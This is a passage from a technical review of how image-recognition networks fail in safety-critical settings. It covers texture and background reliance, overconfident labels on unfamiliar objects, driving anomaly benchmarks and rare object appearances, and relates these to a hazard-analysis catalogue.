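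Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 already recognised with high confidence, and altered them in four ways. Cutting an image into nine squares and shuffling them destroys the overall shape. Shuffling 36 smaller squares also breaks up the parts. A smoothing filter that spares strong edges weakens the texture, and conversion to grey removes the colour. Twenty people saw the images for 0.2 seconds and chose from a list of names. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained, in per cent:

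| | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed and almost three quarters when the parts of objects were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like it depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

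A cue-conflict test shows whether a network follows shape or texture when the two disagree, as in a cow-shaped animal with a camel's coat. A suppression test shows how well the network recognises an ordinary cow after someone has smoothed its coat in the image. Because the tests measure different things, both results can be true of the same network.

There is a further difficulty in comparing the columns of the table. Accuracy may fall further with 36 shuffled squares simply because shuffling does more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image with fixed formulas that involve no neural network, and compute how far apart the categories lie:

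J = spread between categories / spread within categories

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, then compared the results at equal semantic degradation index (SDI). An SDI of zero means that the categories are as easy to separate as they were before the images were altered. All five CNNs tested kept less of their accuracy under blur than under warping, which is the reverse of the order that Burgert and colleagues found.

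The correction may not fully explain that reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled squares with gentler warping. At one representative strength of each, before any matching, the five CNNs kept less accuracy on average under blur (68%) than under warping (72%). Blur also softens outlines along with texture. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for their edge-sparing filter.

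Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim, Lee and colleagues also object to the shape-bias formula because it gives the same score to a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. With new images that show each cue separately, they measured a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 for the cue-conflict images. However, they chose ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture, and a different choice could change the result. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, still treats texture bias as an established flaw and reports 55% for a ResNet-50.

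The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of either opposing paper. CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training can use texture as evidence of category, and on the 2018 images texture usually outweighed shape. Repainting the training set reversed this preference, so the architecture does not force it. How much these networks depend on texture in everyday photographs is still unresolved, and the answer so far varies with the method used to remove texture. A safety engineer can tolerate that uncertainty, because even a network that follows a misleading texture only occasionally may fail to recognise a lorry with a huge photograph of a forest on its side.

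### Transformers and models trained with language

Vision transformers and models that learn from captions generally do better on these tests, though training seems to matter more than the transformer design. In the table above, an ordinary vision transformer scores about the same as a ResNet-50 with modern training, and CLIP comes closest to people. Jiang and colleagues found that five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under blur, compared with 68% for the CNNs. On their new images, Kim and colleagues measured a preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

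A model that prefers shape in such a test does not necessarily recognise whole shapes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because the patches are the same, a model cannot use local texture to tell the two pictures apart. It gets a point only if it labels both correctly, so guessing among the nine categories scores about 1%.

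Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on the anagrams. A vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet training scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a model of the same size trained with captions, scored 77.8%. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%. Training on repainted images raised the shape bias in the cue-conflict test but hardly changed the anagram score. The jump from 22% to 81% in the 2018 experiment may therefore be due more to a weaker response to texture than to better recognition of shape.

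Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, rely on shape more than the old CNNs but less than people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave them the original cue-conflict images and a list of 16 possible answers. The models chose the shape in 53% to 74% of cases, and changing the wording of the question moved the figure between 49% and 72%. The tested models, GPT-4V and its contemporaries, are now several generations old, and the objections to the cue-conflict images apply here too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture on conflict images, while networks guided by text during training shift towards shape.

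### Animals at cameras the network has not seen

Background is harder to study than texture because many other things usually change with it. Beery and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using *camera traps*, which take pictures when something warm moves past. Biologists fix each camera in one place, so it photographs the same bushes for months.

The study used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. A CNN was trained on images from ten of the cameras, then tested on images those cameras took on other days and on images from nine other cameras. The species were much the same in both tests. Excluding empty images, the network mislabelled 19% of the images from the training locations and 41% of those from new locations. More images from the training locations would not have helped much. In a test on images cropped to the animal, accuracy at new locations was 83.0% with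 half of the training images and 83.4% with all of them.

Cropping the images to the animal tests whether the background causes the errors. With cropped images, the error fell to 8% at known locations and 20% at new ones, so much of the original error came from the rest of the picture or from the difficulty of finding a small animal in it. But the error was still more than twice as high at new locations. A cropped image retains some of the vegetation around the animal, and a new location also brings a different camera, angle and light. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that models associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations rather than with the animals. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

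The size of the drop also depends on the task. Beery and colleagues trained other networks to draw a box around any animal without naming the species. The networks' score, which rewards finding animals and penalises false boxes, fell only from about 77% to 71% at new locations. A network evidently needs less knowledge of the location to find an animal than to identify its species.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites two of them. In one, from Canadian parks, the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. In the other, which had 546 cameras, a recent biology model called BioCLIP 2 did poorly at many sites. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports a larger drop. After CLIP was adapted to African camera-trap images, it reached 84.8% on them but only 16.2% on the American images of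 Beery and colleagues. America also has different animals, so the background can explain only part of that drop.

Current systems sometimes work well in new locations. Fergus tested three related models on 1,850 British images from contributors whose pictures were not in the training archive. With fairly coarse species labels, all three were right about 90% of the time. Each model uses a detector to crop the image to the animal, which removes most of the background before classification.

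### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In some positions, a leading object detector of the time missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair instead. Adding the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and a book, and label a real chair as a couch.

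To see how common this was, the team repeated the procedure with 29 images, moving each pasted object in steps of five pixels. At every position they compared the boxes around the original objects with those from the unedited picture, and counted the position as affected if the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, which tolerates a good deal of movement, 20.6% of the positions were affected, many of them simply because the pasted object covered something. When the team kept only the positions in which it covered none of the detected objects, 4.5% were still affected.

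A learned expectation that elephants don't appear in living rooms could explain some of these errors, but not all of them, because pasting a second copy of an object into its own photograph also caused errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several other causes. Cutting out an object leaves abrupt edges that natural photographs lack. Detectors also use pixels outside the box they are labelling, and they discard boxes that overlap too much, so a change in one place can change detections further away. In one picture, a detector labelled a half-hidden cat as a zebra. The label became "cat" when the team blanked out everything except the cat, and "dog" when they filled the area outside the box with noise. The surroundings therefore influence the label, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that influence is a shortcut learned from the training data.

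*ORIC* (2025), a newer benchmark, gives better evidence on expectations. It uses pictures in which object and setting do not fit together to test 18 vision-language models and two detectors that accept any object name. The models overlook objects in unexpected places and report absent objects that would fit the scene. Reporting a keyboard because there is a desk is the same kind of mistake as reporting a cow because there is grass.

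The background often provides useful evidence, so removing it altogether is not a complete remedy. A blurred shape on a road, for example, is more likely to be a car than a boat. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) reports that classifiers do better with the whole image when the background is typical and with only the object when it is not, and proposes combining the two predictions.

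### What the catalogue would have led a tester to photograph

"Texture" refers to different problems in CV-HAZOP and in the work on shortcuts. In CV-HAZOP's stereo tests, texture is the surface pattern that makes matching possible, and the hazard is its absence. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics stay the same throughout, so even a crowd of bottles counts. The cat with elephant skin in their experiment has plenty of texture, and a stereo program could easily measure the distance to it. The problem is that the texture belongs to another animal.

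For misleading texture, the answer to the first of the three questions is yes, because the surface differs from what is normal for the object. The answer to the second is mostly yes. People who recognised either the shape or the texture nearly always named the shape, though many of the images were hard for everyone. The answer to the third is partly yes. "Texture other than expected" directs an analyst to unusual surfaces, and the analyst might reasonably photograph a zebra-striped car. But to choose the texture of a *different category*, the analyst would have to know that networks use texture to tell categories apart.

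For a cow on a sunny beach, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. The catalogue is also of some help here, because applying the guideword "where else" to an object's position could lead someone to put a cow in an odd place. The result for the pasted elephant is mixed. The catalogue covers objects that hide other objects, but nothing in it would lead a tester to expect a cup to go undetected when the elephant is on the other side of the room.

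The catalogue fails most clearly on the new camera locations. A coyote in front of a bush is an ordinary scene in ordinary light for a camera trap, and a biologist can name the animal in most of the pictures. The answers to the three questions are therefore no, yes and no. A guideword prompts an analyst to look for departures from what a scene should be like, but this scene departs only from the 13,553 images in the training set. To find the problem beforehand, someone would have to count which backgrounds go with which species in those images, or test on whole locations kept out of the training set, as Beery and colleagues did.

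## Unfamiliar objects and confident wrong answers

The coyote at a new camera was on the network's list of species, but streets contain things that are on no list, such as a sleigh or a tree stump that has rolled off a trailer. A driver who can't name the object still sees that it is in the way. A network with fixed categories has none for "something else", so it assigns the object to a wrong one, often with high confidence.

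### Why every object gets a label

A recognition network produces one score for each category. The *softmax* function turns these scores into numbers that behave like probabilities:

p(k) = e^s(k) / (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(K))

Here s(k) is the score of category k, and K is the number of categories. Suppose the scores are 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The three exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The car's share is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. Doubling all the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the car's share to about 99.7%, although the network has no new evidence.

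The three results always add up to 100%, so the network has to divide that total among car, pedestrian and cyclist even when the object is a sleigh. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not on whether they are high or low overall, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give the car 94%. A network can therefore be confident even when it finds very little evidence for any category.

Many object detectors can also label a region "background" when it contains no object of interest. This doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar objects, because a detector that labels a sleigh as background reports nothing there. A segmentation network may label the sleigh "road". *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading segmentation network of the time labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence.

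### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, scores move further apart as an input becomes less like anything in the training set, rather than closer together as one might hope. The result covers networks whose layers use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or a similar function made of straight pieces. The networks can also include convolutional layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

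Such a network divides the space of all inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, its scores follow a simple rule:

s(x) = Vx + a

V is a table of weights with one row for each category, and a is a list of constants. The theorem requires only that no region's V contain two identical rows, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network. When this condition holds, then for almost any input x and any confidence level below 100%, the network classifies some multiple αx with at least that confidence.

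The proof follows the straight line from the origin through x and beyond. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, the gap between the scores of the leading category and any rival j is

α (v(lead) − v(j)) · x + a(lead) − a(j)

where v(j) is the row of V for category j. The first term grows with α while the constants stay the same, so the gap grows without limit and softmax approaches 100%. This is the doubling from the earlier example, repeated indefinitely. "Almost any" excludes the few directions in which two categories tie exactly.

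Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a photograph cannot be multiplied without limit. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers, whose layers are not made of straight pieces. The team therefore also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise until networks were 99.9% confident, then brought the pixels back into the valid range. Four ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these meaningless images.

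Unfamiliar photographs are a better guide to what happens on a road. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures from the same set. Its average confidence was 80% on pictures of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of object. This drop was too small to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 72% of those from CIFAR-100.

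Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76%. Training a network to be less confident on noise evidently does not always make it less confident on clear pictures of unfamiliar objects.

### Three driving benchmarks

Researchers test for this problem by putting unlisted objects into street scenes and checking whether a method marks their pixels as unknown. For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) placed objects such as a pallet, a football and a tyre on roads and filmed them with a stereo camera in 13 street settings. The collection has 2,104 labelled frames and 37 types of obstacle, nine of which appear only in the test recordings. As evidence of the danger, the team cites about 150 deaths in the United States in 2011 from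 crashes involving lost cargo.

Fishyscapes came three years later. For one part of the dataset, Blum and colleagues cut out cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects and pasted them into European street scenes from Cityscapes. A method could do well on these images by detecting the pasting, so they also relabelled real images from Lost and Found. They removed the recordings in which the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes has categories for both.

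Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) created *SegmentMeIfYouCan* to add variety. Its anomaly track has 100 web photographs, with 26 types of unlisted object that can appear anywhere in the scene. A car in a new colour doesn't count as an anomaly, because it still fits a listed category. The obstacle track has 327 photographs of objects on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, some at night or on snow.

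In Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, a method gives every pixel an anomaly score, and the user flags all pixels above a threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and *recall* is the share of unknown pixels that are flagged. The main measure, *average precision*, averages the precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the share of unknown pixels in the images, which is only 0.3% for the real images in Fishyscapes. The second measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the method wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

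The table gives average precision in per cent. The "confidence alone" method flags pixels where the network's highest softmax value is low.

| Test | Confidence alone, at launch | Best method at launch | Recent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects (2019) | 12.9 | 62.1 | 95.3 |
| Fishyscapes, real objects (2019) | 1.8 | 34.3 | 93.1 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies (2021) | 28.0 | 85.5 | 96.3 |
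| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles (2021) | 15.7 | 85.1 | 95.5 |

The recent Fishyscapes figures come from *OoDDINO* (2025). Fishyscapes has a small public set and a hidden test set, so figures from different papers may not refer to the same images. For SegmentMeIfYouCan, *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best obstacle score with its own method. That method reached 95.9% on anomalies, slightly behind UNO, a method from 2024.

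Detection of unfamiliar objects has improved greatly since 2019, when catching 95% of the real unknown pixels by confidence alone meant wrongly flagging 45% of the ordinary ones. The method of Delić and colleagues now wrongly flags 0.04% of ordinary pixels on the obstacle track.

### What the high scores leave out

A pixel score gives a large object more weight than a small one, even if a car needs to avoid both. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted objects, and treated an object as found only if the flagged area overlapped enough with the true one. The leading method of 2021 had an average precision of 85.5% on the anomaly track, but when the required overlap was one half, it missed 115 of the 262 objects and raised 421 false alarms.

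Objects are still the harder test. Delić and colleagues used a benchmark that requires a separate outline of each unknown object. Even with the same overlap threshold of one half, their method, the best of the three they compared, scored 67% on road obstacles and 52% on the Lost and Found images from Fishyscapes.

Obstacle tests also leave most of the picture unscored. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the standard scores exclude sky, buildings and vegetation, and adds a test on the whole frame. A deer on the verge would fall outside the scored area until it stepped onto the road.

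A change of surroundings can undo much of the progress. Delić and colleagues tested several methods on ISSU, a newer and larger collection of images with unknown objects. On ISSU's static anomaly images, UNO, the leader on the anomaly track, had to flag only 3% of ordinary pixels after training on ISSU's own streets, but 93% after training on Cityscapes. The unknown objects were the same, so the difference must come from the ordinary streets, which the second network scored as nearly as anomalous as the objects. The method of Delić and colleagues did better, at 17%, but its average precision on those images was only 32%.

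Processing time is another obstacle to using such a method in a car. This one takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 107 metres in that time.

### Measuring how familiar an image looks

Confidence works badly as a warning because it compares categories only with each other. Bayes' theorem shows what gets lost. Let z be the features that a network computes for one patch of an image, and y a category:

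p(y | z) = p(z | y) P(y) / p(z)

The left side corresponds to the network's confidence in y. On the right, p(z) describes how common such features are in familiar scenes. Suppose the features of a sleigh are a million times rarer than those of an ordinary car, whichever category one assumes. Both the numerator and p(z) are then a million times smaller, so the division cancels the rarity that would have shown the sleigh to be unfamiliar, and the confidence doesn't change.

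Delić and colleagues therefore flag patches where p(z) itself is low. They estimate p(z) with a *normalizing flow*, a reversible network trained to reshape a complicated distribution into simple bell curves with a known formula. Blum and colleagues tried the same idea in 2019, but the version that scored best on pasted objects reached only 4.3% on real ones.

Better features explain part of the improvement since then. Delić and colleagues achieved an average precision of 52% using features from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. They achieved 69% with the same network design and features from DINOv3, which learned from images without labels.

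Low probability still means only that something is rare, and harmless things can be rare too. On the obstacle track, which contains road surfaces that don't occur in Cityscapes, the flow-based method that Chan and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 0.8% and raised about 34 false alarms per photograph.

### Training on examples of the unknown

Another remedy is to show the network objects outside its categories during training and teach it to spread its confidence evenly over the categories when it sees one. This method led both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan in 2021, with a score of about 85%, compared with 28% and 16% for confidence alone. A simpler variant adds "unknown" as an extra category.

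No set of examples can cover everything, though, and a network may learn to recognise those examples rather than unfamiliar objects in general. Delić and colleagues note that the quality and coverage of the examples limit such methods. The training can also harm ordinary recognition. In the tests by Blum and colleagues, adding the extra category lowered the network's intersection over union on normal Cityscapes scenes from 80% to 70%.

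Training on examples of outliers may no longer be necessary. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining and reports higher average precision on the real Fishyscapes objects than any of the outlier-trained methods in its comparison.

### Finding obstacles without naming them

A car doesn't need to know what a sleigh is in order to avoid it. Pinggera and colleagues used stereo geometry to look for anything that stands up from the road. For each small patch of the image, their program fits two flat surfaces, one roughly level like a road and one roughly upright like an obstacle. It then checks which surface better explains the two camera images, and reports an obstacle if

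ln p(images | upright) − ln p(images | level) > ln γ

The threshold γ sets how much stronger the evidence for an obstacle has to be. The test uses no list of categories, so the program treats a sleigh and a car alike.

The program could detect obstacles just 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away. The team's camera had a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so an object of that height at that distance is about six pixels tall in the image (2,300 × 0.05/20). Over the whole test set, with every obstacle given equal weight, the program covered about 40% of the obstacles' area while making three false detections per frame. In one scene, the program and all the rival methods missed a square timber because the timber lay too low.

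This remedy brings back the hazards of classical stereo vision. The program reports a result only where a patch has enough texture, so it may report nothing over much of a smooth, plain box. CV-HAZOP is a good guide here because its entries on missing texture and overexposure describe conditions that can prevent the program from producing a result.

Later systems combined geometry with learning. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) combined the stereo method with a neural network that judges appearance. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) used a large model's confidence together with depth estimated from one camera. The 2026 method works well on the road obstacles it was designed for and less well on objects elsewhere in the scene.

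Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it doesn't need daylight or texture. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) published lidar and camera recordings of unexpected objects on roads. Some were there by chance, while the team placed others, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

Early results were poor. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an average precision of 6.9% for a group of networks that sort each laser point into known categories and treat disagreement among themselves as a warning. To catch 95% of the unknown points, the group also had to flag 37% of the ordinary ones. The confidence problem recurs here with a different sensor, so the result does not show that lidar is bad at detecting that something is on the road.

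### Detectors that accept any word

*Open-vocabulary* detectors seem to remove the fixed list. They build on models such as CLIP, which turn pictures and words into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. The user types in the names of objects, and the detector labels each image region with the name whose embedding is closest to the region's. If engineers find that sleighs are a problem, they can add the word "sleigh" without retraining the network.

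Vision-language classifiers take their list of categories from the prompt, which is a real advance on a list that designers fix before training. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) reports that six such classifiers, given the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, labelled between 62% and 78% of its test photographs correctly. But the list in the prompt, like the one fixed before training, omits any object that nobody thought of.

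Miller and colleagues measured the effect by running every image twice, once with the full list of names and once without the names of the objects in the picture. In the second run, any label was wrong. They then looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the correct labels from the first run and reject the errors from the second.

CLIP gave 31,023 correct labels in the first run and 50,000 wrong ones in the second, so 38% of all its labels were correct. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct labels raised this share to only 46%. For seven open-vocabulary detectors, the corresponding figures were between 6% and 22%. Unlisted objects are much rarer on a real road than in this test, so a larger share of the accepted labels would be correct there. Even so, the test shows that the models' confidence is a poor way to separate known from unknown objects.

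Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more names to the list, the obvious fix, led to more mistakes on both listed and unlisted objects, since a longer list contains more names that almost fit.

Adding the word "object" to a detector's list of categories doesn't help much either. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, gave the detector YOLO-World the names of the known categories plus "object". It found 13% to 17% of the unlisted objects on one benchmark of everyday photographs and 26% to 29% on another. Some older detectors that were designed for unknown objects and didn't use language did about as well. YOLO-World tended to give unlisted objects the name of a similar category and to miss those that resembled nothing on the list.

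Li and colleagues improved this considerably. They subtracted a multiple of the known categories' average embedding from the embedding of "object", to get an embedding that points towards objects *other than* the known ones. They also trained a check for each category that rejects poor matches. With both changes, the detector found 71% to 78% of the unlisted objects and remained about as accurate on the listed ones. These figures measure recall, which doesn't include how often the detector reports an unknown object where there is none.

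Newer systems still depend on lists of object names. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) presents a detector that finds objects in driving scenes when given a text prompt for each class. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) notes that a "prompt-free" mode of open-vocabulary detection chooses from 4,585 fixed tags. The paper's own system first uses a separate network to find whatever looks out of place, then uses a language-trained model to name it.

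Language can also help by naming what is familiar. Delić and colleagues ask a segmentation model to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", then remove any anomaly flags from those areas. They tried this on PixOOD, an older method, after grouping its flags into segments. On one test set, the share of ordinary pixels it had to flag fell from 25% to 15%. This works because the familiar parts of a street are few enough to list, unlike the things that might fall onto it.

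Open-vocabulary models have therefore reduced the problem without removing it. They recognise far more kinds of object, and engineers can add new ones to a model's list in seconds. But an unmodified detector still fails to report or misnames most objects that are not on its list.

### A sleigh on a dry road

Suppose a wooden sleigh lies on a dry street at noon, and the network labels it "car" or "road". The answer to the first of the three questions is no, because the light, air, surface, lens and sensor all behave normally. The answer to the second is yes, because a person looking at the picture sees an object in the lane, even if they have never seen a sleigh.

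For the third question, the relevant entry in CV-HAZOP is again the one on incomplete models. An analyst who uses it to look for missing objects need not think of the sleigh, because a bathtub or a rolled-up carpet would expose the same gap. Zendel and colleagues, who created the catalogue, criticised their field in 2015 for treating robustness as a matter of statistics and not assessing how a system responds to highly unexpected data.

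The answer is still only "partly", because the entry omits the most important deviation here: the wrong label may come with 99% confidence. A tester who expects wrong labels to come with low confidence might plan for the car to slow down whenever confidence is low, and consider the problem solved. They would discover that this safeguard fails only if they recorded the confidence as well as the label for each photograph, and no guideword applied to lamps, lenses or surfaces suggests doing so.

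## Rare appearances of familiar objects in driving data

*Rare appearances* are unusual looks, poses or forms of objects whose category the model knows, such as a lorry lying on its side, a pedestrian in a Halloween costume or a car carried on a trailer. A driving network's training data contains thousands of lorries, but nearly all of them are upright. Adding a category doesn't help with these objects, because they already have one, unlike a sleigh, which confuses the network because no category fits it. Researchers can easily overlook rare appearances because they usually keep their counts and scores by category.

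### What an average over a class hides

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in costume. A detector that finds 95% of the ordinary pedestrians and none of the costumed ones finds 9,481 people, or 94.8%, and a shortfall of 0.2 points is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

Averaging the scores of all classes partly protects a rare *class* from being overlooked. If pushchairs are one of ten categories and the detector misses every pushchair, the average can drop by as much as ten points, however few pushchairs there are. Within a class, every member has the same weight, so the common members determine the score. Zendel notes that whatever is common in the test data has the most influence on the result. A tester can compute a separate score for pedestrians in costumes only if somebody has marked which pedestrians wear one.

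A detector can be much less precise on unusual-looking pedestrians than on pedestrians overall. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo ranked pedestrians by how unusual they looked to a detector. The detector's average precision was 76% on all pedestrians and 11% on the most unusual 5%.

### What a million frames can miss

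If an appearance occurs in a fraction p of all frames, the chance that n independent frames contain none is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If an appearance occurs on average once in a million frames, a collection of a million frames has about a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of not containing it.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If n frames contain no overturned lorry, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

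p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Even if a million frames contain no overturned lorry, the true rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a camera that takes ten frames a second would record one frame of an overturned lorry about every nine hours.

Real recordings contain less information than this suggests, because consecutive frames show the same street and people. At ten frames a second, a million frames cover only 28 hours, or 5,000 clips of 20 seconds. If each clip counts as one independent observation, the upper limit becomes 3/5,000, or one clip in about 1,700.

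Rare appearances also come in many kinds. Suppose there are a thousand, each occurring once in a million frames. Together they turn up in about one frame in a thousand, so a car meets them often. Yet in a million independent frames, about 370 kinds will be missing and about 370 others will appear exactly once, leaving no second example for testing.

Small samples also limit the tests. A detector that recognises all ten overturned lorries in a test set could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 26% of such lorries in general.

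### Buses turned upside down

Graphics software can produce rare poses on demand. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light. They placed each object on a plain background to remove clues from the surroundings. Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier at the time, labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly. The researchers then rotated the objects at random about all three axes and moved them around. For the median object, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of these images correctly.

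Small rotations were often enough to cause an error. Each test started from a pose that the classifier recognised and changed one angle at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8° for pitch (nose up or down), 9° for roll and 10° for yaw (turning left or right). Lighting mattered much less. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.3 points between bright, medium and dark scenes. Ball-shaped objects, which look similar from every side, caused far fewer errors.

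Other networks failed on most of the same poses. Alcorn and colleagues selected images that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, mislabelled more than 99% of them, and YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, mislabelled 75.5%. One possible reason is that photographers take most pictures from a few usual angles, so the training data for all these networks lacked the same poses.

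Training AlexNet on the missing poses helped mainly with the objects used in the training. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but for seven other objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%.

The 3% figure is not an estimate of performance on the road, because random rotation makes a bus standing on its bonnet as likely as a bus on its wheels, and some of the random positions make the object small or crop it. The numbers also apply to an older generation of networks rather than to current models.

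### Finding rare objects in Waymo's recordings

A company with years of recordings probably already has many unlabelled examples of rare objects. Jiang and colleagues' method searches for them. It uses a lidar detector, which draws three-dimensional boxes around objects, so the exact gains may not carry over to cameras. But the shortage of rare examples affects any detector that learns from such recordings.

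The team gave the detector human labels for 10% of Waymo's public training recordings and withheld the rest. For every object it finds, the detector computes a list of features. The team compressed each list to ten numbers and trained a normalizing flow to estimate how common each combination is. An object's rarity score is

r = −ln p(x)

Here x is the ten numbers and p(x) is their estimated probability density. If a trailer's features are a thousand times less common than a saloon car's, its score is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The team used learned features because flows trained on raw images tend to respond to local pixel patterns rather than to the kind of object. The highest-scoring vehicles included flatbed trailers, a lorry's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, along with a few labelling mistakes.

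Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from *hard* ones. A distant car half hidden behind a van is hard because the laser returns only a few points from it, and a thousand more training examples would not supply the missing points. The sensor captures a flatbed trailer 20 metres away well, but the trailer is rare. The detector's training data contains few objects like it, so more examples should help. This is nearly the same as the distinction between lost and misused information.

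To test whether the distinction matters, they trained five copies of the detector from different random starting weights and looked for objects on which the copies disagreed. Disagreement can mean that an object is either rare or hard. The team therefore discarded objects with 200 laser points or fewer and those at least 50 metres away. As a rough check, they counted how many of the selected objects were vehicles more than 7 metres long, which are known to be uncommon:

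| How the team selected objects | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Rarity score | 30.6% |
| Rarity score, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

The team then added human labels for 1,268 *tracks*, each of which follows one object through a recording, or about 3% of the remaining tracks. A more powerful program labelled the others automatically, and the detector was retrained on all the labels. Its average precision on large vehicles rose to 57.1%, compared with 43.6% when all the additional labels were automatic. (The paper's reported gain of 30.97% is the relative increase.) A detector trained on human labels for all the recordings reached 60.2%. The method matched that result when humans labelled 6% of the remaining tracks instead of 3%.

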